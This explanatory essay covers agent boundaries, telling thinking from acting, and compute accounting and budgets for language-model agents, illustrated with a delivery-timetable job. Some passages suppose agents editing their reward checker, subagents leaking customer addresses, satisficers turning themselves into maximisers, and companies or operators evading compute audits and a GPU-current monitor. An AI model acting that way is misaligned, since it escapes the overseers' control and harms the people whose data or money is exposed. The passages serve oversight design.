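Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can be part of someone's mind. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory may serve the other as the notebook serves Otto, and an accountant may hold some of a client's beliefs. This requires a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. A permanent subagent that the harness consults about every contract could meet these requirements. The 20 regional schedulers probably could not, because the first agent started them for a single job and had not seen their findings before the reports arrived.

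But a notebook does nothing between readings, whereas a subagent chooses its own steps, uses its own tools and may start further agents. An accountant who holds a client's beliefs about tax is still a separate person who can embezzle. Similarly, a subagent can be part of the first agent's problem-solving and still be an agent with conduct of its own. Overseers can therefore use both descriptions, counting the subagent's tokens towards the whole job and recording separately that this subagent copied the addresses.

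Rupert sets aside the question of whether groups have mental states, on the grounds that it confuses most people. Overseers can set it aside too, since they only need to know what each member of the group did.

A useful way to tell whether a component is an agent is to check whether it runs its own loop and selects its own actions, because its name can be misleading. *AgentOrchestra* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines standard ways to convert agents, tools and environments into one another. A research agent can become a search tool, and an agent that simulates a market can become the environment in which other agents train. A log may therefore show a call to a search tool when the tool was an agent that made hundreds of decisions.

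Osler points out that conversational systems add another complication, because they can be both an aid to thinking and something like another person. A chatbot may store a user's false belief and also affirm and elaborate it, giving the user the kind of confirmation that people normally get from each other. Something similar could happen between agents. If a subagent runs on the same model as its parent and receives the parent's account of the problem, its agreement looks like a second opinion but adds little independent evidence.

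### What the agent cannot change at will

In reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This usually includes a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles, even though they are inside the body. The reward is always outside the agent, because an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left to solve. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, just as someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still have to solve it.

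The control rule differs from parity on the interpreter, because it assigns the interpreter's results to the environment. A subagent's report belongs there too, since the parent chooses the instructions but not the findings. The two tests conflict because parity is about where the problem gets solved, while the control rule is about what a decision maker has to take as given.

The control rule also affects which permissions the agent should have. In the timetable example, the program that checks deliveries and adds up costs serves as the reward. The diagram puts this program outside the agent's control, so the agent must not be able to edit it in practice.

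However, the rule gives an odd result if we apply it literally to a language-model agent. It would put the agent's notes inside the agent and its model outside, because the agent can overwrite its notes at any time but normally cannot change its model's parameters. Schneider reports that lifelong learning in agents is still mostly limited to altering instructions and leaves the underlying model unchanged. Sutton and Barto avoid this kind of problem by letting the boundary follow from the states, actions and rewards chosen for a particular task. They also allow several agents in one complicated robot, each with its own boundary, where one agent's high-level decisions form part of the situation that a lower-level agent faces. A parent and its subagents fit this description well.

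### Four places to draw the line

A language-model agent has four natural boundaries: the model alone, the model and its harness, everything the agent controls, or everything its principal is accountable for. Here, an agent controls whatever it can start, direct or stop, which is a looser standard than Sutton and Barto's absolute control.

| Boundary | What it takes in during the timetable job | A question it suits |
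|---|---|---|
| Model | The first agent's 200,000 tokens | Which of two models schedules better in the same harness? |
| Model plus harness | The same tokens, with the loop, history, notes and built-in tools | Will this product perform the same way next week? |
| Everything the agent controls | 4.2 million tokens, 64 core-hours and 80 processor-hours | How much may this job use? |
| Everything the principal answers for | All of that, with earlier work and discarded runs done for the team | Who has to put it right when something goes wrong? |

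If we count only the model as the agent, nearly everything interesting in the timetable job happened in the agent's environment. This definition is reasonable for comparing two models if everything else stays fixed, but it describes poorly what the team bought, because the model could not have done the job without its harness.

Counting the harness as part of the agent matches the definition that van Duijn and colleagues use. It is also close to what the conditions on Otto's notebook support, since the history, the notes and the standing interpreter meet those conditions best. But this boundary can make the accounting depend on where a program runs. The optimisation program's 64 core-hours fall inside the boundary if it runs on the harness's own machine, but outside if the agent sends the same program to a rented server.

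A boundary around everything the agent controls removes that difference. It includes all 21 agents, the optimisation program and the eight processors. If the agent can only read the table of earlier results, the table and the computation that produced it stay outside. This is the natural boundary for a cap, because an agent cannot avoid the cap by passing work to helpers.

The widest boundary covers work done for the principal, which here is the team. It adds the earlier scheduling work, if the team commissioned it, and runs whose timetables the team threw away. It may also include other agents working for the team, which matters if they share a budget or can see the same customer data. This boundary only identifies the work an agent does on people's behalf, and how far they should answer for that work is a moral and legal question. It is usually the hardest of the four boundaries to measure,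 because the records may belong to several companies.

No single boundary is right for all of these purposes, but some boundaries defeat the purpose they were drawn for. A limit's boundary is too narrow if somebody could comply by moving work outside it without doing less work. In a capability test, the boundary should include anything that would affect the score if it were changed, possibly the notes or the number of subagents. Otherwise, the tester should at least hold those things fixed and report them.

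Being free to choose the boundary also makes misleading claims possible. Suppose a supplier advertises that its agent cut delivery costs by 8 per cent using 200,000 tokens. The saving took 21 agents and eight rented processors, but the token count covers only the first agent. Each figure is accurate under some boundary, but together they make the agent look far more efficient than it was. Results and resource use should be measured within the same boundary, and whoever runs the comparison should fix that boundary before the run.

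A boundary based on control also moves while the job is running. The boundary contains no rented processors when the agent starts work, and eight once the cloud provider accepts its request. If the agent returns its timetable without shutting the machines down, they keep running under its credentials and costing the team money. A harness that checks a limit only when the agent starts or finishes would miss them.

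## Telling thinking from acting

Letting an agent think freely but making it ask before it acts is a simple rule, but it is unclear how to apply it when the agent acts in order to think. In the timetable job, running the optimisation program would count as thinking and sending out a van would count as acting. But the agent also rented machines and started 20 subagents in order to think, which could count as either. Much of the vocabulary for discussing such cases comes from a study of a video game.

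### Extra moves in Tetris

In Tetris, shapes fall one at a time down a screen 10 squares wide and 30 high, and the player turns them and shifts them sideways to fill rows. For *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) recorded the timing of every keystroke as people played. They also timed three players as they compared shapes shown at different angles, and wrote a program, RoboTetris, that played the way standard theories of skill predicted. It encodes the falling shape, chooses a place for it, plans the moves, and only then makes them.

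A player who worked like this would never turn a piece more than necessary. Pieces arrive in a random orientation, so a shape with four orientations needs zero to three turns, averaging 1.5. People turned the pieces more than that, and occasionally began within 100 milliseconds, before the whole piece had appeared. Wrong early guesses are a poor explanation for the extra turns, because a player who turns a piece too far needs up to three more turns to recover.

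Kirsh and Maglio argue that the extra turns made thinking easier. A player can turn a piece 90 degrees on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, while they estimate, from a pilot with only three players, that turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200. Turning a piece as it emerges also reveals its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players did this most with pieces that they could not yet identify from the visible part and its column. *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action* (1992), a forerunner of the study, drew on games by more than 30 people.

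Players moved the piece to the wall and back before about 1 per cent of drops straight to the bottom, apparently to count columns. This habit is especially hard to explain as progress towards a goal. Ordinary drops started on average 13 to 16 squares above the landing place, depending on the player's skill. Drops after this routine started 19 to 20 squares above it, where it is easier to misjudge the column.

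Kirsh and Maglio call such moves epistemic actions, meaning physical actions whose primary function is to improve thinking by reducing the memory it takes, the number of steps or the chance of error. A pragmatic action is one whose primary function is to bring the agent closer to its physical goal. To fit both into a theory of planning, they propose that each state should record the physical situation p and the player's information i. Moving a piece to the wall and back then looks like this:

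(p, i) → (p′, i) → (p, i′)

The board ends where it started, but the player knows more.

Kirsh and Maglio concede, however, that it is often hard to prove why a player turned a piece, because one turn can both help the player identify it and put it in the right orientation. Neth and Payne (2002), in *Thinking by Doing*, looked for epistemic actions in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They note that these actions differ from others only in their motives and effects on thinking, not in anything directly observable. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, found that the share of moves that players later undo rises as they improve, so apparent waste isn't a reliable sign of poor play.

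### When a computation is worth its cost

Research on rational computation approaches the problem from the other direction, by treating a piece of thinking as an action with a price. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied this idea to game-playing programs, which must repeatedly choose between examining another position and making a move. CogSci Summaries, a collection of readers' notes, gives their formula for the value of a computation S as

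V(S) = U([S]) − U(α)

Here α is the external action that currently looks best, and U(α) is the utility of taking it now. [S] is the state of the world after the computation, and U([S]) is the utility of that state. Utility depends only on the external part of a state, so knowing more has no value unless it leads to a better action.

Suppose the agent will act as soon as S finishes, and the cost of computing does not depend on which action follows. Then U([S]) equals U(α_S) − C(S), where α_S is the action that looks best after the computation and C(S) is the cost of the time and resources used. The agent can't know the result in advance, so it has to work with an expected value. The computation is worth running when

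E[U(α_S) − U(α)] > C(S)

The left side is the expected gain in decision quality. Suppose another hour of searching for timetables costs $30, including the delay, and has a 10 per cent chance of finding one that saves $1,000. The expected gain is $100, so the hour is worth $70 more than it costs. Once the chance of that saving falls below 3 per cent, the agent should stop and return its best timetable.

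Russell and Wefald's Othello program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions, even though both used the same method to evaluate positions. Russell and Wefald also show that valuing each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards is wrong in general. For instance, loading the delivery orders does not improve any decision until another program uses them.

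This theory assumes that computations affect the outside world only by using up time and resources. How much a simulation uses therefore usually doesn't depend on how bad the simulated action would be. Simulating a van that arrives six hours late takes as much computation as simulating one that arrives on time, but trying the late schedule on real customers has all the consequences of the delay. The formula is also written for a single decision maker, so harm to anyone else affects the answer only if somebody includes it in U or C.

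### Where language-agent research draws the line

The formal distinction that language agents inherited came from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, a method in which a model alternates written reasoning with tool calls. If A is the set of ordinary actions, they give the agent the larger set

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language. An action from L is a "thought". It does not affect the external environment and returns no observation, and its only result is that it becomes part of the context for the next step. In their question-answering tests, A contained a Wikipedia search, a command to find text on a page, and a command to submit the answer.

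The line between thinking and acting depends on whether anything comes back from outside the agent. Looking something up on Wikipedia therefore counts as an action, even though the agent does it only to think better. Yao and colleagues examined 200 attempts at questions that need several linked facts, half by ReAct and half by a model that only reasoned. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 per cent of the reasoning-only model's failures and none of ReAct's. However, 23 per cent of ReAct's failures came from unhelpful search results.

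*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's gains on planning tasks and attributes the gains to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test problem. This does not affect the definition, which *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still uses.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) draws the line between thinking and acting further out, at the edge of the agent's memory. Internal actions are reasoning, retrieving from long-term memory, and learning, which means writing to long-term memory. External actions involve physical surroundings, people, other agents or digital systems such as websites. For doubtful cases, the paper suggests considering how far the agent controls a resource and how closely the parts depend on each other. The live Wikipedia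 is external because other people can change it, but an offline copy that only the agent can write to is internal memory. Running code counts as reasoning in an internal virtual environment and as external action on an external machine. Elsewhere, however, the paper lists code execution in general among the external actions. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, repeats the internal-external split.

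Fu and colleagues sort code by whether the agent uses it to reason, to act or to model its environment, though a single script could do all three. *From Perception to Action* (2026), a paper on agents that work in physical space, distinguishes errors in symbolic tool calls, which software can catch and retry, from physical errors, which may cause permanent damage.

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, bring Kirsh and Maglio's distinction to language-model agents. They describe three ways to prepare for a decision. An agent can acquire missing evidence, for example by looking up a road restriction. It can transform evidence it already has, as when it sorts orders by delivery time. It can also probe, which means changing something to see how the system responds. Their rule for choosing among these steps resembles Russell and Wefald's:

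e* = argmax { E[V(I_e) | I, e] − c(e) }

I is the agent's current evidence, I_e is its evidence after step e, V is the expected value of the later decision and c(e) is the cost of the step. The agent can also commit immediately, which has no cost and adds no evidence. Liu and colleagues point out that the rule can only rank steps that the agent's tools and interfaces make possible. An overseer can therefore make a dangerous step unavailable instead of relying on the agent to rank it low. They also note that c(e) covers several kinds of cost, and that privacy and safety may work better as fixed constraints than as part of c(e).

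### Seven operations

The agent could use any of the seven operations in the table below purely to find a better timetable. The first, a hidden reasoning token, is a piece of text that the model writes before its answer and that the user does not see. The table assumes that the model runs on a provider's computers, and that the sandbox runs on the team's own machine, has no network access and works on copies of files. The column on revealing information covers what other people or companies might learn.

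| Operation | Changes anything outside? | Reveals information to others? | Lasts beyond the run? | Uses others' resources? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning token | No | Only to the model's provider | Only if someone keeps the text | The provider's processors, very briefly | Nothing outside to reverse |
| Program in a sealed sandbox | No, if the seal holds | No | Only the output that the agent keeps | No | Yes, by deleting the sandbox |
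| Web search | Usually only server logs | Yes, the query | Yes, if the search company keeps its logs | The search company's and websites' computers | No, since the query has left |
| Note saved to disk | Yes, a file | To anyone who can read the file | Yes | No | Yes, until someone relies on it |
| Rented server | Yes, a bill and an occupied machine | Yes, any data the agent uploads | Yes, until someone shuts it down | The cloud provider's machine | The machine stops, but the money is gone |
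| Subagent with tools | Anything its tools can change | Anything it sends out | If it saves files or starts other work | The model provider's, and any its tools reach | Only as far as its tools allow |
| Training a small model | Yes, a new model file | If the file or training data leaves the team | Yes | Only if the agent rents processors | Yes, by deleting every copy |

ReAct's line falls after the first row, leaving one thought and six actions. The boundary based on memory groups the rows differently. The sandboxed program, the note that only the agent can edit, and the training of a small model for part of the agent's reasoning would be internal, while the web search and the rented server would be external. The subagent could be either, because the paper treats dialogue with other agents as external but groups components designed to depend on each other into a single agent.

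Neither grouping sorts actions by their consequences. Saving a note or training a model is internal but can affect the agent's behaviour for months, whereas a harmless search is external and may leave only a log entry. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* warns that internal changes can be dangerous, because an agent able to rewrite its own procedures might introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions.

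Reversibility does not solve the problem either, because software can retry a failed search but can't take back a query that contained a customer's address. The last column also depends on time. If the agent deletes a wrong note at once, it does no harm, but if another agent has already planned a week of deliveries from the note, deleting it won't correct the plan.

### Why a safety rule should follow effects

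The table shows that an action's purpose and its effect can differ. Suppose a subagent sends 500 customers' addresses to a public route-planning site to find out how long journeys take. It does this only to think, but it has still disclosed the addresses. Or suppose it places a test booking with a depot to see how quickly the depot replies, then cancels the booking. The network and the orders are unchanged, but somebody at the depot may have rearranged a shift. Liu and colleagues raise the related problem that probing another agent or a group can change the behaviour the probe was meant to reveal.

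This separation mattered less in Tetris. Kirsh and Maglio explain that a keystroke there always has the same effect, with no hidden states or other agents to interfere. The board was also the only physical state that concerned the player, so moving a piece out of its column and back only lost time. But a language-model agent's action can leave the state of its task unchanged and still affect bills, logs, other people's plans or the load on a company's servers.

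Whether a safety rule applies should therefore depend on an action's effects. The leak was just as bad for the people whose addresses it exposed, even though the agent was only thinking. Purpose is also hard to check because, as Liu and colleagues put it, purpose "is not visible in an action's surface form". They propose recording the pending decision, the evidence before and after the step, and the change that the agent expected. This record is worth keeping, but part of it has to come from the agent, which may be wrong about its own reasons. If a rule exempts thinking, whether it applies will depend on the agent's account of those reasons.

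A program may do something its author did not foresee, so the rule should depend on what an operation could change, given its permissions, and not on what it turns out to change. A subagent that can only read contracts cannot book a depot, whatever it concludes. Permissions need precise descriptions, but *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning* (2026) observes that agent systems typically name their actions without formally defining how each one changes the state. An overseer learns almost nothing from a tool name like "run command". The description should list the files, accounts and network addresses that the tool can reach, and the harness should enforce the list.

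For the timetable job, a rule based on effects might require approval before the agent does any of the following:

- sends the team's data outside its systems
- commits money beyond a set allowance
- alters anything that other people rely on
- leaves something running or stored after the job ends

The optimisation program could run in its sandbox without approval. The eight rented processors would need approval if they cost more than the allowance or received customers' addresses, even though they only searched for timetables.

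Purpose still matters for other decisions. Russell and Wefald's formula depends on it, because nobody can estimate how much a computation will improve a decision without knowing which decision it serves. A stated purpose can also expose a problem, as when a subagent says it is checking road restrictions but opens the payroll file. That mismatch is a reason to stop the subagent.

### The case for a sharp line

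The best case for a sharp line follows ReAct in treating whatever the model writes for itself as thought and every tool call as an act, regardless of purpose. The harness already handles every tool call, so it can apply this line automatically, and nobody has to judge motives or predict consequences. The line also protects deliberation, because an agent has to consider a bad plan before it can reject it. A rule that treated considering a plan as a step towards carrying it out would discourage the agent from examining its mistakes. A rule based on effects seems to have no natural stopping point, because generating even one token uses some electricity.

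Drawing the line at the tool call is partly right, because text that stays inside the model has almost no direct effect on the outside world, and an overseer has good reason to let the agent explore bad options there. But it also counts a few lines of sandboxed arithmetic as acting, just like renting eight processors. A coding agent can make hundreds of calls before it answers, and a person who has to approve each one will probably stop reading them carefully. If the overseer exempts calls that are "just computation", the line again depends on the purpose of the call.

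An overseer can draw a sharp line between thinking and acting that still depends on effects, by building it into the system. The harness can provide a sandbox with no network connection and no credentials, give it copies of the files it needs, cap its processor time and delete it at the end. Inside the sandbox, the assumption behind Russell and Wefald's formula nearly holds, because trying a disastrous timetable does no more harm than trying a good one. The cap also addresses the worry about electricity, since the overseer decides in advance how much the agent may use without asking. Anything that needs to reach beyond the sandbox must first pass a check on its possible effects.

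This line between thinking and acting is only as reliable as the sandbox's isolation. A sandbox around one tool, like the one in Codex, does not contain an agent that has other tools. The result also has to leave the sandbox eventually, and a timetable that looks cheap but breaks a road restriction can do harm once the team adopts it. Proposed oracles, systems meant only to answer questions, have the same problem.

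## Counting all the computation behind a result

A harness can cap the processor time inside one sandbox, but the timetable job also used subagents, rented machines and a table computed months earlier. To find out how much computation the job took, the team needs a compute account, which is an itemised total of all the computation behind a result, inside and outside the model.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in counting cost and computation create loopholes. They are writing about laws that apply to AI developers above a certain cost or computation threshold, but a supplier can exploit the same ambiguities when advertising an agent as efficient.

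### Drawing up the account

The team can draw up its account in four steps:

1. List the sources. Fix the boundary, then follow every call from the first agent to the text it read and wrote, the programs it ran, the machines it rented and the subagents it started, and then do the same for each subagent.
2. Choose a unit, and write down the rate for converting everything else into it.
3. Measure each source where a log or bill exists, estimate the rest, and label the estimates.
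4. Mark anything that nobody on the team can see as unknown. Leaving it out would count it as zero.

The list should include work that produced nothing. If the team ran the whole job five times and kept the cheapest timetable, the account for that timetable covers all five runs. It should also include any time the rented processors sat idle before someone shut them down.

Casper and colleagues also want accounting standards that do not discourage companies from reducing risk. Reporting the computation used for safety checks separately helps, because if it counted the same as the search for timetables, a team could shrink its total by removing the program that monitors the agent.

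Research papers often count only part of the computation behind a result. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to suggest ideas for solving mathematics problems to a 32-billion-parameter model. On hard problems, the share that the larger model solved in at least one of 128 attempts rose from 19.0 to 39.2 per cent. The comparison matches only the larger model's number of attempts, so it leaves out the smaller model's computation. That computation is probably tiny per problem, since the smaller model writes one list of ideas while the larger one writes 128 answers. The comparison also leaves out the training, which is a bigger omission because the larger model had to attempt the problems many times to show which lists of ideas worked.

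### What a token costs

A language model uses each of its active parameters about once per token. It multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token.

N includes only active parameters because some models send each token through only part of the network. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion of them for any one token, N is 100 billion. Companies that sell access to their models often keep N secret, and the account should then give a range because N is a guess.

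The estimate applies to tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. If N is 100 billion, each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. An agent that reads 500,000 tokens of contracts and writes 200,000 tokens therefore uses 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting only the written tokens would give 4 × 10^16 FLOP.

Rereading can take far more computation. In the earlier example of 100 calls, the model rereads 9.9 million tokens of the agent's own text. Without prompt caching, this takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, 50 times as much as writing the text did. Perfect caching removes nearly all of this extra work. But caches expire, and if the harness changes an early part of the prompt, the model has to process everything after the change again. The account should therefore separate cached from uncached input, using the provider's usage reports if they list the two separately.

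Cached context still takes some work, which 2N also leaves out. For each new token, the model's attention mechanism, the part that relates tokens to one another, consults every earlier token in the context. In a standard design this adds about

4 × layers × width × context length

The 2N estimate, which counts two FLOP per parameter for each new token, leaves out the computation needed to attend to the context. This adds about 4 × layers × width × context length FLOP per new token, where the width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. With 80 layers and a width of 10,000, which corresponds to roughly 100 billion parameters, the addition equals the 2N estimate at about 62,500 tokens of context. At 200,000 tokens it is more than three times as large. Models that attend to only part of their context need less.

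Processing a token in training takes around three times as much compute as reading or writing one in inference, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. That is about 6N FLOP per token. If the agent trained a small model of 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, it would use 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1,500 times as much as writing its own 200,000 tokens.

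### The timetable job in FLOP

The account below counts 2N FLOP per token and leaves out the computation used for reading. It assumes each processor core performs 5 × 10^10 FLOP per second and each graphics processor runs at half its top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Source | Amount | FLOP | Share of the known total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's text | 200,000 tokens | 4 × 10^16 | 0.03% |
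| Optimisation program | 64 core-hours | 1.2 × 10^16 | 0.01% |
| 20 subagents' text | 4,000,000 tokens | 8 × 10^17 | 0.6% |
| Rented graphics processors | 80 processor-hours | 1.44 × 10^20 | 99.4% |
| Table of earlier results | One lookup | Unknown until the team decides how to spread its cost over later uses | Not included |

The rented processors did 3,600 times as much computation as the first agent's tokens required. Counting every token that all 21 agents wrote would still miss more than 99 per cent of the known computation.

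Large errors in the assumptions would not change this. If the model had ten times as many active parameters, tokens would still make up less than 6 per cent of the total. If the graphics processors ran at 5 per cent of their top speed instead of 50 per cent, they would still do 360 times as much computation as the first agent's text required. Rereading is the most important correction. If every agent made 100 calls and nothing was cached, rereading would add about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, more than a quarter of the known total.

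The optimisation program has the smallest share of the computation, but it may have mattered more than its FLOP suggest. In one hour it produced a complete timetable with an exact cost, using less than a third of the computation behind the first agent's text. For the route through 15 stops, a model that wrote out the program's 7 million steps as text would use 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about two trillion times as many operations as the program. Exact calculation takes up little of a compute account because computers need so few operations to do it. The account therefore doesn't measure how much each source contributed to the result. To measure the program's contribution, the team would have to run the job again without it.

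### FLOP, processor-hours, money and time

FLOP can be used to add up very different kinds of work, but the total depends on the conversion rates. The optimisation program's 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP is an estimate of what 64 cores could do in an hour. The true figure may be much lower, because scheduling programs spend much of their time comparing whole numbers, which does not count as floating-point work. A 16-bit multiplication also counts the same as a more precise 64-bit one.

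Processor-hours come directly from a log or a bill and include idle time. But the team can't simply add hours from different kinds of processor, because at the rates above, one hour on a graphics processor represents 10,000 times as many FLOP as one hour on a core.

A dollar total covers both tokens and machines, and it is what the principal pays. But prices change. According to Joan Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?*, Amazon's cloud business raised one of its prices for an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October 2026. At those prices, the job's 80 processor-hours would cost $415 in August and $478 in October. The Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites a finding by the data firm SemiAnalysis that the hourly cost of H100s on one-year contracts had risen 60 per cent in a year. After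 such a rise, an agent would look much less efficient in dollars even if it used the same amount of computation.

Elapsed time matters to whoever is waiting for the timetable, but it is a poor measure of computation. Eighty processors running for one hour do as much work as eight running for ten.

Researchers sometimes match experiments on a convenient count, such as training steps, that hides differences in computation. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained models of four sizes to sell, giving each the same number of training steps. The improvement from training grew with size, from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest, on a scale from −0.3 to 1. But each step takes more FLOP in a larger model, so they caution that the comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of computation.

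The team should keep the raw quantities, including chip types, and publish its conversion rates with the total, so that anyone who disagrees with a rate can recalculate. This also helps with legal thresholds, since the EU's AI Act sets its training compute threshold in FLOP but does not prescribe a single way to count them.

### Services that hide their computation

Suppose the agent also asks an outside service for journey times between depots, and the service returns a table and charges $2. The team can't see whether the service looked up the times or ran a large simulation.

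The bill gives a rough upper limit on the computation. At $5.97 an hour, $2 pays for about 20 minutes on an H100. At the speed assumed for the rented processors, that is 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or 15 times the computation behind the first agent's text. The limit fails if the service sells below cost or gets its computing more cheaply, and a free service gives no limit. The response time is also weak evidence, since a service can answer quickly by using many machines at once.

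The account should list the number of calls to the outside service, the charge and the range of possible FLOP separately from the known total. If the service is another language model, the team can usually count the tokens it bought but may have to guess N. A supplier can lower its visible total by moving its own work to such a service, even if the amount of computation stays the same, so this entry should be checked when the total falls suddenly.

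### Accounts for a whole company

Some researchers want AI companies to publish compute accounts so that outsiders can tell whether a company has slowed its development of more capable systems. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor would have to confirm that the computation it can see matches the company's report and that the company is not using any hidden computation. Lifland also notes that a company could evade some restrictions by using other companies' models for its own AI research, which is the problem of hidden services on a larger scale.

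Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such accounts might work. A company would log every workload in a database, with its GPU-hours, chip type, time window and user. Entries for research and development would also identify the code and data, while those for inference would identify the model and the tokens and keep the transcript, unless the company had agreed not to retain the customer's data.

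The entry for each research job would also point to the agent that started the job and to the workloads and agents that the job started. An auditor could use these pointers to trace work from a first agent to its subagents and the machines they used. But a record kept in GPU-hours has no obvious place for work on ordinary processors, so it could leave out the optimisation program's 64 core-hours.

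The company would next convert its chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and estimate how much of its hardware was idle. People and AI classifiers would then sort the work into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities". Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. In their example, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of the company's computation, serving customers 19 per cent and idle hardware 7 per cent. They concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. The classification is difficult because it depends on purpose. The same coding agent could write the same program for a customer or for the company's own researchers, and only the work for the researchers would count as capabilities.

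They suggest that companies publish the results about every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. Projects that used more computation would be more likely to be chosen. An independent auditor would check the report.

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic method would not hold up if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. This figure is their estimate for a proposed system, not a result from a completed audit. How much the error matters depends on the limit the company has to meet. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider capping capabilities research at 15 per cent from January 2027. If the error is a share of all the company's computation, a company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent. They roughly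 estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress, by a year. They also say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

Dean and Larsen's diagram of the scheme marks seven attacks, five of them on the logging. Of these, they worry most that companies will use external computation or misclassify capabilities work. Both can happen without anyone deliberately lying, because staff who need to meet a target have reasons to move work elsewhere or describe it generously. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state that they are doing neither, through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They accept that executives could still lie, or that employees could conspire without the leadership knowing.

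An auditor may be able to check some of this with physical measurements. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as measurable features of computing hardware. These features indicate a machine's capacity, but an auditor also needs to know what the machine is running. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current supplied to a graphics processor for 23.4 hours and fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work, which was idling and inference. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. A monitor based on the model caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted inference, with a median delay of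 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This method checks the type of work but does not count FLOP. It also depends on an accurate reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm for almost all of the idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator ran training during the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. An auditor would therefore need to supervise the recording.

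## Setting a run-time budget that covers tools and helpers

A compute account records what a job has already used. A run-time budget limits the tokens, time, money or other resources a job may use, and software enforces the limit while the job runs. (Legal thresholds on training compute are separate, since they count the computation used to produce a model.) Run-time budgets are an obvious way to control costs, but there is also a safety argument for them from research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

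### Why searching less can be safer

*Mild optimization*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of asking a very capable AI system to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, while a system that optimises as hard as it can keeps trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score, and might cover galaxies with pink cars to do so. The entry prefers mildness mainly because strong optimisation puts stress on any flaw in the system's goal or safeguards. The discussion forum LessWrong (2020) presents mild optimisation as a way to reduce the effects of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a bad guide once someone optimises for it.

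Suppose that in the timetable job, the program that checks timetables is missing a weight limit on one bridge. Timetables that send heavy vans over the bridge look cheaper than any legal one, and they make up a share p of all candidates. If the agent examines n candidates at random and returns the one that looks cheapest, the chance that it returns an illegal timetable is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

If p is one in a million, examining 1,000 candidates gives a 0.1 per cent chance of an illegal timetable. A million candidates raise the chance to 63 per cent, and ten million make it almost certain. A program that improves its best timetable step by step could find the bridge much sooner, because every step towards it looks like a saving.

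Arbital discusses a related proposal by Jessica Taylor, the quantilizer. Roughly, it picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of outcomes instead of aiming for the single best one. This makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as it would be under a random choice. By the formula above, the same ceiling applies to returning the best of 100 random candidates. Limiting the number of candidates therefore gives some of a quantilizer's protection, provided that harmful plans are rare among the candidates.

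A budget also makes a run safer. It forces the run to stop, so a person can review what the agent has done before deciding whether to give it a larger budget. It also limits any harm that grows with use, for example by capping an agent at 200 calls to a paid service when it might otherwise make 15,000.

The main doubt in this literature is whether a mild optimiser stays mild. Arbital considers a system that accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. This rule permits extreme plans as well as mild ones, including a plan in which the system replaces itself with a hard optimiser. Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, listed in LessWrong's *Mild Optimization*, makes a similar claim in its title (a satisficer is a system that accepts any good enough result). Building a harder optimiser may also take the first system little effort. Arbital therefore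 proposes that the optimising power of anything the system creates should count against the system's own limit. The entry describes this kind of behaviour as hard to exhibit in the machine learning of its day, but a language-model agent can now start another agent with a single tool call.

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* is more optimistic. It argues that an agent that has to economise on computation has a reason to search less hard for a plan, because searching itself uses computation. This is close to Russell and Wefald's rule for when to stop computing. But it relies on the agent's estimate of what more searching would gain. If the missing weight limit makes a huge saving look possible, the estimate will favour searching longer when the team needs the agent to search less. A fixed limit stops the search regardless of the estimate.

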